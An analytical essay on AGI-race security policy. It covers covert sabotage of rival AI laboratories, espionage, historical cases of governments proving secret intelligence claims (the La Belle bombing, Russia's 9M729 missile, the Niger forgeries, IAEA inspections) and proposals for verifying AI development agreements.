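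In the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller of RAND points out another drawback of covert sabotage. An attacker who expects to stay hidden is hard to deter with threats of retaliation. Secrecy can therefore make attacks more common, even if it makes each one less likely to escalate. To use invented figures, if an open attack had a 30% chance of starting a wider conflict and a covert one had a 5% chance, ten independent covert attacks would together have about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Fearon, another contributor, adds that people who know their systems may have been hacked cannot tell an attack from their own mistake. He thinks this could make military planners more cautious. In a tense AI race, it could also lead a laboratory to blame a rival for an ordinary crash.

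### When better evidence makes an attack more likely

Whether leaders attack depends more on what they believe about AI than on what is true. Mueller argues that a state could attack because it expects its rival to gain an overwhelming advantage, even if that advantage is imaginary. He cites Japan in 1941, which desperation drove into a disastrous war. He also warns against assuming that Chinese leaders share Washington's fears, since they may be content to let American companies develop the technology first and then put it to better use themselves.

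Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous period is before the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can reason and plan across many fields, when governments cannot tell what their rivals have or intend. In her essay in Kreps and colleagues' collection, she argues that faster development could be safer if governments could see enough of it to form steady expectations, through published evaluations and rough figures for computing power, without giving open access to everything. She accepts that a state that reveals more than its rival may be at a disadvantage, and suggests small steps that each side can verify.

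Publishing the evidence would do most to lower the risk of escalation when the truth is less frightening than the rumour. In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By the autumn of 1961 satellite photographs had shown that it had very few, and American fears of a surprise attack eased. Washington then publicly announced that it was far stronger than the Soviet Union. This may have made the Soviet leadership feel more exposed, and some historians think the embarrassment contributed to Khrushchev's decision to put missiles in Cuba.

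Evidence that confirms a state's fears about its rival can raise the risk of escalation. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) distinguishes wars that begin because governments misjudge each other from wars that begin because they cannot make believable promises about the future. Better evidence can reduce misjudgement, but it does not reassure a state that correctly sees its rival about to become much stronger and has no reason to trust the rival's restraint. *Against racing to AGI* lists preventive war among the catastrophic risks of AI for this reason, and describes it as particularly plausible if the leading state cannot credibly commit to not using AGI for domination. An official who is 40% sure that a rival has started automated research might wait for more information, but might recommend an attack if 95% sure.

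Publicity spreads alarm about intentions as well as capabilities. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report by the former American official Jacob Stokes, examines how AGI could affect competition with China. According to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, Stokes thinks cyber sabotage "might not provoke large-scale retaliation" and calls missile and bomb attacks the most dangerous option. Yet the article's headline presents bombing as his advice. A Chinese reader who saw only the headline would get an exaggerated idea of what an American analyst outside government was proposing. Mueller advises the United States not to oversell what AGI could do militarily, but admits that companies seeking investment have a much louder voice.

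### Spying that looks like theft

Collecting the evidence can cause a crisis even before an accuser publishes anything. Jason Ross Arnold objects in AI Frontiers that MAIM relies on espionage, and that there is "a fine line" between watching a rival's progress and stealing its secrets. A spy who copies a model's weights can test how capable the model is, but the copy also gives the spy's country the model. Someone with access to the laboratory's training logs may also be able to corrupt the training. The victim cannot tell which of these the intruder intended, and cannot safely assume that the intruder only wanted to monitor its progress.

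Arnold notes that the United States and the Soviet Union tolerated some of each other's spying, though failed missions sometimes came close to causing dangerous escalation. American U-2 flights show how much that tolerance could depend on silence. Soviet radar had tracked the aircraft since 1956, but Moscow mostly avoided publicity because it was embarrassed that it could not shoot them down. In May 1960 it shot one down and captured the pilot. Washington first claimed that the aircraft had been studying the weather, then admitted the truth. Khrushchev had known about the flights for years, but a summit in Paris collapsed after they became public and President Dwight Eisenhower took responsibility for them.

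Released evidence about an AI laboratory could have the same effect, because publishing an intercepted message would also reveal that a foreign service had been reading the laboratory's communications. Open-source evidence is much less provocative in this respect. A government that cites a commercial satellite image or a published test reveals no intrusion, and the accused can check the material without first having to look for an informant. When public evidence is good enough to support a request for an explanation, using it is safer than releasing stronger secret intelligence.

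### RAND's critique of MAIM and its alternative

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr doubt that intelligence about AI could be good enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious point at which a state should attack. Mazarr restates their argument in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. Each government would watch the other with "an intensity verging on paranoia", and the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". A state that expected sabotage would also have reason to hurry, because reaching superintelligence first might let it prevent the attack.

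Publishing evidence would not solve this by itself, because governments could agree on every fact about a laboratory and still disagree about whether it had crossed a line. Agreeing on the line beforehand would probably help more. Hendrycks and Khoja, who defend some ambiguity, point out that nobody has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid, although the United States has never said exactly which attack would bring a nuclear response. But a country knows when it is attacking a power grid, whereas a laboratory that gradually gives its AI systems more of the research might cross a vague line without noticing. A precise line also has a drawback, according to Mueller, because a rival can safely go right up to it.

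Mazarr proposes an alternative to MAIM called Resilient Equilibrium. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many uneven steps, with no single moment at which one country could subdue the rest. He wants the United States and China to promise formally not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also keep up in AI, learn as much as it can about Chinese progress, and make its infrastructure and society harder to damage. He argues that nuclear deterrence was stable during the Cold War because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM depends on both sides being ready to strike first.

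Frelinger and Mueller's strategy, published in April 2026, has a similar aim. They would make the AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's new AI-enabled weapons as they appear, without trying to win the race or slow it down. This changes how much a government needs to know, because a government that could survive a rival's breakthrough could wait for an explanation or an inspection. A false positive would then be much less likely to end in an attack.

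Mueller acknowledges that states pay for most resilience measures in advance and that private companies may resist the expense. Other countries might also misread these measures as threats. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid hardening AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation, while Mueller thinks many resilience measures threaten nobody. Both views are reasonable, but for different measures. A rival could easily mistake moving a secret laboratory underground for a bid for dominance, but would probably not see backup systems for hospitals that way. A government could reduce the risk of misreading by publishing what it is protecting and why, without details that would help an attacker.

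The speed of recursion is a bigger uncertainty. If it took years, as Mazarr's account of gradual change suggests, a resilient country would have time to adapt and to correct its mistakes about a rival. If it took weeks and produced weapons that no existing defence could stop, waiting for better evidence could be fatal, and a promise not to attack would be hard to keep. Mazarr's plan would also need a great deal of intelligence about Chinese laboratories, so Arnold's objection to spying would still apply. American agencies would have to break into some of the same networks that MAIM's saboteurs would target, and Chinese officials who discovered them would have only an American promise that they were there to spy and not to sabotage.

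## Can a government prove a secret claim without exposing its sources?

On 5 April 1986 a bomb in La Belle, a West Berlin discotheque popular with American soldiers, killed two of them and a Turkish woman and injured about 230 people. Nine days later the United States bombed Libya, and President Ronald Reagan explained why in a televised address, which Smithsonian Magazine's *Ronald Reagan and Moammar Qadhafi* reprints. He said that on 25 March Tripoli had sent its embassy in East Berlin orders for an attack. He also said that the embassy had told Tripoli on 4 April that the attack was coming and had reported success the next day. By giving these details, Reagan made his case more believable but also revealed to Libya that Americans were reading its messages.

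### What Reagan's disclosure cost

According to an internal history of the NSA, the American agency that intercepts foreign communications, Second World War commanders who acted on intercepts had a plausible cover story, but Reagan had none. The history describes the damage done when, on 18 April, Tripoli told the foreign posts of al-Marafiq, the organisation whose representative in East Berlin had reported the bombing, to stop sending enciphered messages.

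The speech or the air raid probably prompted Tripoli's order, which came only four days after the speech. The speech may not have been the only cause, because an American magazine had reported on 7 April, eleven days before the order, that the United States was reading Libya's communications.

The NSA then made its own intelligence harder to use. A senior official stopped further reporting on terrorism until the agency had a new security system. At first, the system allowed only paper copies for a short list of readers. Officials at the State Department and the White House complained that the system was too slow, and the NSA had to relax the rules.

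It is hard to say how long the loss lasted. For *Publicity to complicate U.S. spying, experts say*, Whittle (1986) interviewed former intelligence officials the day after Reagan spoke. Some expected a long silence from Libya. Others thought it would eventually go back to electronic messages, because the alternative was couriers, and believed public support was worth the loss. William Odom, the NSA's director, later spoke of "just deadly losses" on Libya, which he blamed on news reports. He gave no details and said people would have to take his word for it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Harmful News Leaks Cited*. Claims about the damage from disclosure therefore often rest on secret evidence too, and intelligence officials have some reason to exaggerate the damage.

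Reagan's speech also appears to have jeopardised a much larger operation, according to *The intelligence coup of the century*, The News International's reprint of a *Washington Post* investigation. Libya used cipher machines from Crypto AG, a Swiss company. The CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned the company and had weakened its machines. Iran, another customer, arrested one of the company's salesmen in 1992. The CIA nevertheless kept the operation going for decades.

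The disclosure did not convince everyone. Hersh (1987), in *Target Qaddafi*, reported that West Germany immediately challenged the intercepts. He also found that the NSA's own North Africa specialists, the people best able to catch a mistranslation, had still not seen them ten months later. Reagan sent emissaries to brief European leaders orally on the intelligence, and the messages eventually satisfied the German chancellor, Helmut Kohl, according to Time's *Hitting the Source*. In 2001 a Berlin court convicted four people and found that Libya's secret service had helped to plan the bombing. The judge could not establish whether Muammar Gaddafi had ordered it, and complained that the American and German governments had been reluctant to share their intelligence.

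A private warning can also expose a source, or seem to. In late March 1986, before the bombing, the State Department told East Germany to restrain Libyans who were planning an attack in West Berlin. According to the NSA history, East German files show that the warning convinced officials there that the United States had an agent among the plotters. American officials later said there was no human source. A government that wrongly suspects an informant may punish an innocent person.

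A rival can also learn from released intelligence what to hide. John McLaughlin, a former acting director of the CIA, told The Cipher Brief that he knew of at least one country that had later used declassified intelligence it received to deceive the United States on the same issue. He did not name the country, but India fits the description. In December 1995 the American ambassador showed Indian officials satellite evidence that they were preparing a nuclear test, and India called the test off. It hid its preparations much better in 1998. The disclosure worked for more than two years but then helped cause an intelligence failure. McLaughlin still thought it useful for Russia to know what the United States knew, and believed such messages had occasionally slowed Russian actions.

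American officials may have to make a similar choice about AI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises that RAND runs to prepare for such crises, in which participants discuss an imagined emergency with someone playing the national security adviser. Rich Girven of RAND lists a scenario called Cyber Surprise, in which participants consider, among other questions, whether to reveal knowledge of a Chinese AI capability. Such an exercise can bring out disagreements between officials who want allied support and those who want to protect their access, but it can't show whether Beijing would find the source, which matters most to the decision.

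### Sharing with allies: the 9M729 missile

A government can limit these harms by showing its evidence only to allies. The dispute over Russia's 9M729 cruise missile shows that this can work well, but slowly. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. The United States began privately raising a suspected violation with Russia in 2013 and publicly accused it in July 2014. But the Federation of American Scientists' *Russia Declared In Violation Of INF Treaty* noted that the public report did not identify the weapon or the date. The United States released the missile's Russian name only in late 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*.

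In November 2018, Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats finally explained the alleged violation to journalists. *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation* records his claim that Russia had exploited an exception in the treaty, which let a country test a longer-range missile from a fixed launcher on land if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. Russia flew the 9M729 well over 500 km from a fixed launcher, then flew the same missile less than 500 km from a mobile one. Each flight could look lawful alone, so the Americans had to show that both involved the same missile. The Diplomat's *Revealed US Intelligence Chief Clarifies the Nature of Russia's INF Treaty Violation* (2018) suggests that this would require advanced methods such as intercepting telemetry, the data a missile transmits in flight. Publishing the intercepts could have shown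 Russia which signals to encrypt.

Coats complained that Russia kept demanding more information in order to learn how it had been caught. An innocent government would also ask for more information, so the requests are weak evidence of guilt. It is more telling that, according to Coats, Russia admitted the missile existed only after the United States published its name, and then switched to arguing that the missile could not fly far enough to break the treaty.

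The allies came to agree with the United States late in 2018. *Standoff Over INF Treaty Enters New Phase* (Eckel, 2018) relays a *Spiegel* report that American officials had shared raw intelligence, including satellite images of a flight and evidence about the companies that made the missile. On 4 December, NATO's members jointly declared that Russia had broken the treaty (NATO, *Statement on Russia's failure to comply with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*, 2019). Better evidence may not fully explain their agreement. President Trump had threatened in October to leave the treaty, and allies that wanted to blame Russia for its collapse had a reason to take a joint position.

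People outside those governments still had to trust them. In January 2019 Russia showed foreign military officers the missile's launch canister and said its range was 480 km, but the officers could not verify the range by looking at the canister. The treaty ended that August. In October 2025 Ukraine's foreign minister said Russia had been firing the 9M729 at Ukraine, and Ukrainian officials said one had flown more than 1,200 km. Outsiders could then examine photographs of wreckage, nearly seven years after NATO's declaration.

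In November 2018, the Dutch government offered an apparent check on the accusation. Its ministers wrote to parliament that the Netherlands could "independently confirm" the new missile, citing unspecified intelligence, according to The Moscow Times' *Dutch Ministers Accuse Russia of Developing Cruise Missile Violating INF Treaty* (2018). This was important support if Dutch spies had collected their own evidence, but worth much less if Dutch analysts had only re-examined American data. The public could not tell which had happened.

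### How much is a second source worth?

Suppose that 5% of the AI projects a government watches are dangerous, and that a source flags 80% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the harmless ones. Among 1,000 projects, the source would flag 40 of the 50 dangerous ones and 95 of the 950 harmless ones. Only 40 of the 135 flagged projects, or about 30%, would be dangerous. Most flagged projects would be harmless, even though the source is fairly good, because harmless projects are so much more common.

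Suppose a second source has the same error rates and makes its mistakes independently. On average, it would flag 32 of the 40 dangerous projects but only 9.5 of the 95 harmless ones. When both sources flag a project, the probability that it is dangerous is 32 ÷ 41.5, or about 77%. If the second source merely repeats the first, it flags all 135 projects and the probability stays at 30%.

| What the second source does | Probability that the project is dangerous |
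|---|---|
| There is no second source | 30% |
| It reports independently and agrees | 77% |
| It copies the first half the time, reports independently otherwise, and agrees | 41% |
| It always repeats the first | 30% |
| It reports independently and disagrees | 9% |

In the middle row, an official who treats a partly copied source as independent would be 77% sure when 41% was right. The last row is a reason to look for sources that might disagree, since one independent source's failure to confirm the alarm would make it much less credible.

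Intelligence services have made this mistake with serious consequences. In 2001 and 2002, a foreign service sent the CIA reports that Iraq had agreed to buy uranium from Niger, and in October 2002 the United States obtained documents that seemed to confirm them. The reports appear to have been based on those same documents, which were forged. The United States gave copies to the UN's nuclear inspectorate, the International Atomic Energy Agency, in February 2003. Inspectors exposed the forgeries largely through ordinary internet searches. One letter carried the signature of a foreign minister who had left office in 1989.

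Sources can also share an error without copying each other. An analyst who counts cooling fans and another who studies chip imports may work in different countries and never speak, but both would mistake a large, harmless cloud service for a dangerous AI project. An engineer's account of who directs the experiments would add more evidence, because any errors in it would have different causes. When allies say they agree about a laboratory, outsiders should ask what could have misled all of them.

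### Turning a secret into a lead

An accuser can sometimes prove its claim without revealing its intelligence by saying where to look and letting others collect their own evidence. In August 2002 an Iranian exile group announced that Iran was building a secret nuclear site near Natanz. That December the Institute for Science and International Security, a private group in Washington, published commercial satellite images and argued that the site was a uranium enrichment plant. The exiles had described it as a fuel production plant, so the institute both confirmed and corrected their tip. Inspectors visited in February 2003 and saw centrifuges.

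American officials used a similar method against the Abu Nidal Organization, a Palestinian terrorist group, in the 1980s. According to the NSA history, intercepts had revealed the group's network of front companies and bank accounts. The officials put details of its operations in a small handbook, which the State Department gave to governments that hosted the group's offices. Those governments could then investigate companies on their own territory without reading the intercepts. They closed offices across Europe, including in Warsaw and East Berlin.

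A government can support a secret claim with public evidence only where such evidence exists. James Clapper, a former director of national intelligence, told The Cipher Brief that open sources would be unlikely to reveal plans for a staged attack. Automated AI research is similarly hard to detect from open sources, and outsiders' estimates of data centres are sometimes wrong.

Inspectors can go further because governments have agreed to let them in. The IAEA starts with what a country has declared, then compares it with satellite images, tips from other countries and its own samples. Laboratories in several countries test the samples without knowing where they came from, which makes it harder for an accuser or a sympathetic technician to influence the result.

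The IAEA's dispute with North Korea shows the value of different kinds of evidence. In 1992 the agency's chemical analysis suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. The United States separately supplied satellite images of two suspected waste sites. In February 1993 inspectors showed the images to the IAEA's governing board in a closed meeting, and the board demanded access. The chemical analysis gave the board evidence that did not depend on the American images being read correctly. Although the inspectors had convinced the board, North Korea refused access and announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

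A more recent case shows how long it can take to check a claim, even when inspectors have access. In September 2018 Israel's prime minister said publicly that Iran had hidden nuclear material in a warehouse in Turquzabad, a district of Tehran. Inspectors took samples in February 2019, after Iran had removed containers from the site. In November, 14 months after the accusation, the IAEA reported that it had found uranium particles at a place Iran had not declared. The particles had survived the clean-up, and the Israeli source remained secret.

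An accused state may have to answer secret evidence even when international inspectors handle the case. In 2008 the IAEA asked Iran about documents that allegedly described work on a nuclear warhead. Member states had supplied much of the material only in electronic form and had not authorised the agency to give Iran copies. Iran called the documents forgeries and said it could not properly examine them. That complaint was fair, because documents alleging an Iraqi uranium deal with Niger had earlier proved to be forged, even though the IAEA found the information about Iran credible overall.

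Regular inspections can help conceal that a tip prompted a visit. If inspectors visit a laboratory only after receiving secret intelligence, the laboratory can infer from their arrival that it has an informer or an intruder. One more visit reveals little when inspectors already visit many sites at random. Their questions could still expose the source, so they would need to ask the same questions elsewhere.

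### A panel that keeps its methods secret

A trusted panel could study sensitive material and publish only its conclusions. Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, proposes such a panel for AI in *Proving the Negative* (2026). He wants experts to test systems for monitoring AI development before governments rely on them in an agreement. The experts would agree in advance which methods of cheating to test, disclose who was paying them, and have others repeat the work. Some tests could be public. If a test might teach someone how to cheat, a panel with security clearances, or one that both sides trusted, would keep the methods secret but release its conclusions and ranges of uncertainty.

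Daley's panel would judge monitoring systems rather than accusations against particular laboratories, so nobody would have to show it an informer's report. The panel would, for instance, simulate a hidden training run and measure how often the monitors detected it. It would also produce the error rates that the earlier calculation assumed. Nobody yet has a tested figure for how often satellites, chip records or informers would raise a false alarm about automated AI research.

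Judging an accusation would be much harder. Washington would not show a Chinese panel member what it had learned from inside a Chinese laboratory, and Beijing would not trust a panel of Americans. The investigation into the sinking of the South Korean warship *Cheonan*, which killed 46 sailors in March 2010, shows the problem. Experts from South Korea, the United States, Britain, Australia and Sweden concluded that a North Korean torpedo had hit the ship, and displayed pieces of the torpedo. South Korea refused to let North Korea send its own inspectors. China and Russia did not endorse the finding, and the UN Security Council condemned the attack without saying who was responsible. Including neutral Sweden helped, but the other four countries were allies or close partners, and North Korea had no say in choosing the experts.

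| Method | Who might be convinced | Who must trust whom |
|---|---|---|
| Private sharing | Allied governments | Allies trust the accuser not to select misleading evidence, and the public trusts the allies |
| Open-source corroboration | Anyone who can examine the material | Most people trust the analysts' interpretation |
| International inspection | Most governments, and perhaps the accused | The accused trusts inspectors with its secrets, and other countries trust their competence |
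| Joint panel | Governments that accept its members | Both sides trust the panel with sensitive material, and the public trusts its conclusions |

Cryptography can remove some of this need for trust, but it cannot prove that an informer is honest, which matters most here. A government could publish a coded fingerprint of a prediction and reveal the prediction months later, which would prove that it had not changed the text. It would also have to commit to revealing its failures, or it could register 20 predictions and show only the three that came true. A zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement about data is true without revealing the data, could let a laboratory prove that its computer records met some rule. As Daley points out, such a protocol cannot determine how much remaining risk a government should accept.

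### The alleged Chinese nuclear test

A shared monitoring network can provide independent evidence about one government's accusation against another. On 6 February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the US State Department's top arms-control official, told a disarmament conference in Geneva that China had secretly tested a nuclear device on 22 June 2020. He said China had used decoupling, exploding the device in a large underground cavity to muffle the shock. China denied the accusation. The organisation that monitors compliance with the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty said its worldwide network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at the time of the alleged explosion.

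Later that month another State Department official, Christopher Yeaw, added a claim that outsiders could check. He said a seismic station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event about 720 km away, at China's Lop Nor test site. The monitoring organisation replied that the station had recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart, but that these data alone were not enough to determine the cause. It also said its network could detect explosions of roughly 500 tonnes of TNT or more.

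A rough calculation shows why the recording could not settle the matter. Seismologists often estimate the yield of an underground explosion in hard rock with a formula like this one, where *Y* is in thousands of tonnes of TNT:

magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀ *Y*

A magnitude of 2.75 corresponds to a yield of about 5 tonnes for an explosion packed tightly into rock. Under ideal conditions, setting off the explosion in a cavity, known as decoupling, can make it look about 70 times smaller, so the same signal could come from nearly 400 tonnes. It could also come from a small earthquake or a conventional explosion. The formula that converts magnitude to yield is uncertain for events this small, but even if the result were off by a factor of two, the possible explanations would still be very different.

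The network narrowed the dispute by giving both sides and independent seismologists a recording that did not come from American intelligence. The recording made a large, ordinary nuclear test on that date very unlikely, but it could not confirm a small hidden one. Yeaw said he had seen further data and thought there was very little chance that the event was anything but an explosion, but the public had to take his word for it. His government also had a stake in the answer, because President Trump had called the previous October for the United States to test nuclear weapons on an equal basis with other countries.

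Radioactive gas could have shown that an explosion was nuclear, but a well-sealed test may leak none, and the most useful gases decay within weeks or months. Inspectors who drilled at the right spot might still find residue, but the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty allows on-site inspections only once it is in force, which requires ratification by China, the United States and several other countries.

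Diplomats have argued over this gap for more than 60 years. Daley recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States asked for seven, because seismometers could not always distinguish a nuclear test from an earthquake. Each number reflected a political judgement about how much doubt to accept. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests.

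### What would an AI equivalent need?

Every underground explosion shakes the ground, which a monitoring network can measure, but the start of automated research may leave no sign outside the building. An AI monitoring network would therefore have to place monitors inside the data centres, with the owners' consent.

Daley describes what this might look like for the United States and China. Both would declare any training run above an agreed amount of computing before it began. Laboratories and cloud companies would keep records that they could not secretly alter. A jointly run technical office would compare these with inventories of chips and ask for access if something looked wrong. Inspectors could then check a tip against a declaration, as the IAEA does. Harack and colleagues think governments could verify some AI agreements with existing hardware, though their scheme for data centres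 would need new equipment.

This would still miss automated research that used a model the laboratory had already trained, because there would be no new training run to declare. Daley acknowledges that models can gain new abilities by doing more computation when people use them. To find out whether people still directed the research, inspectors might need to sample experiment plans and see who had approved them. A laboratory could defeat a simple version of this check by having an employee sign whatever the AI proposed, so inspectors would have to interview staff and check whether anyone ever rejected a proposal.

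Every such check would also show a rival how the laboratory works. Even simple records of chip use could reveal the timing of experiments and how quickly a country could shift its computers to military work. Daley wants the monitored side to be able to see exactly what inspectors collected, kept and passed on, but he concedes that nobody has shown this would work against a determined state. He expects a vicious circle in which fear of spying leads a country to restrict access, the missing data leave doubts, and opponents of the agreement cite those doubts to demand more intrusive checks. Better analysis by AI could make this worse by letting a rival learn more from the same records.

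Speed may be the hardest requirement. Inspectors took about a month to examine the Niger forgeries and much longer to examine the Turquzabad samples. An AI laboratory could copy a finished model to another country in far less time. Daley argues that a system that finds a forbidden training run only after it has ended and someone has copied the model "provides information, not a warning". He wants monitoring during training, a fast way to challenge suspicious activity, and penalties that start with extra inspections or limits on market access.

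If recursion takes months or years, inspectors with standing access might answer an accusation in time for a government to choose something milder than sabotage. Secure records would help, because a laboratory could preserve them as soon as it received a complaint and inspectors could check them on arrival. If recursion takes days, the inspectors would have to be there before any accusation, with monitors running and an agreement about what each side may do when an alarm sounds. Neither country has made such an agreement. A government that received an alarming tip tomorrow could share it with allies within hours but would have no neutral body to send to the laboratory.
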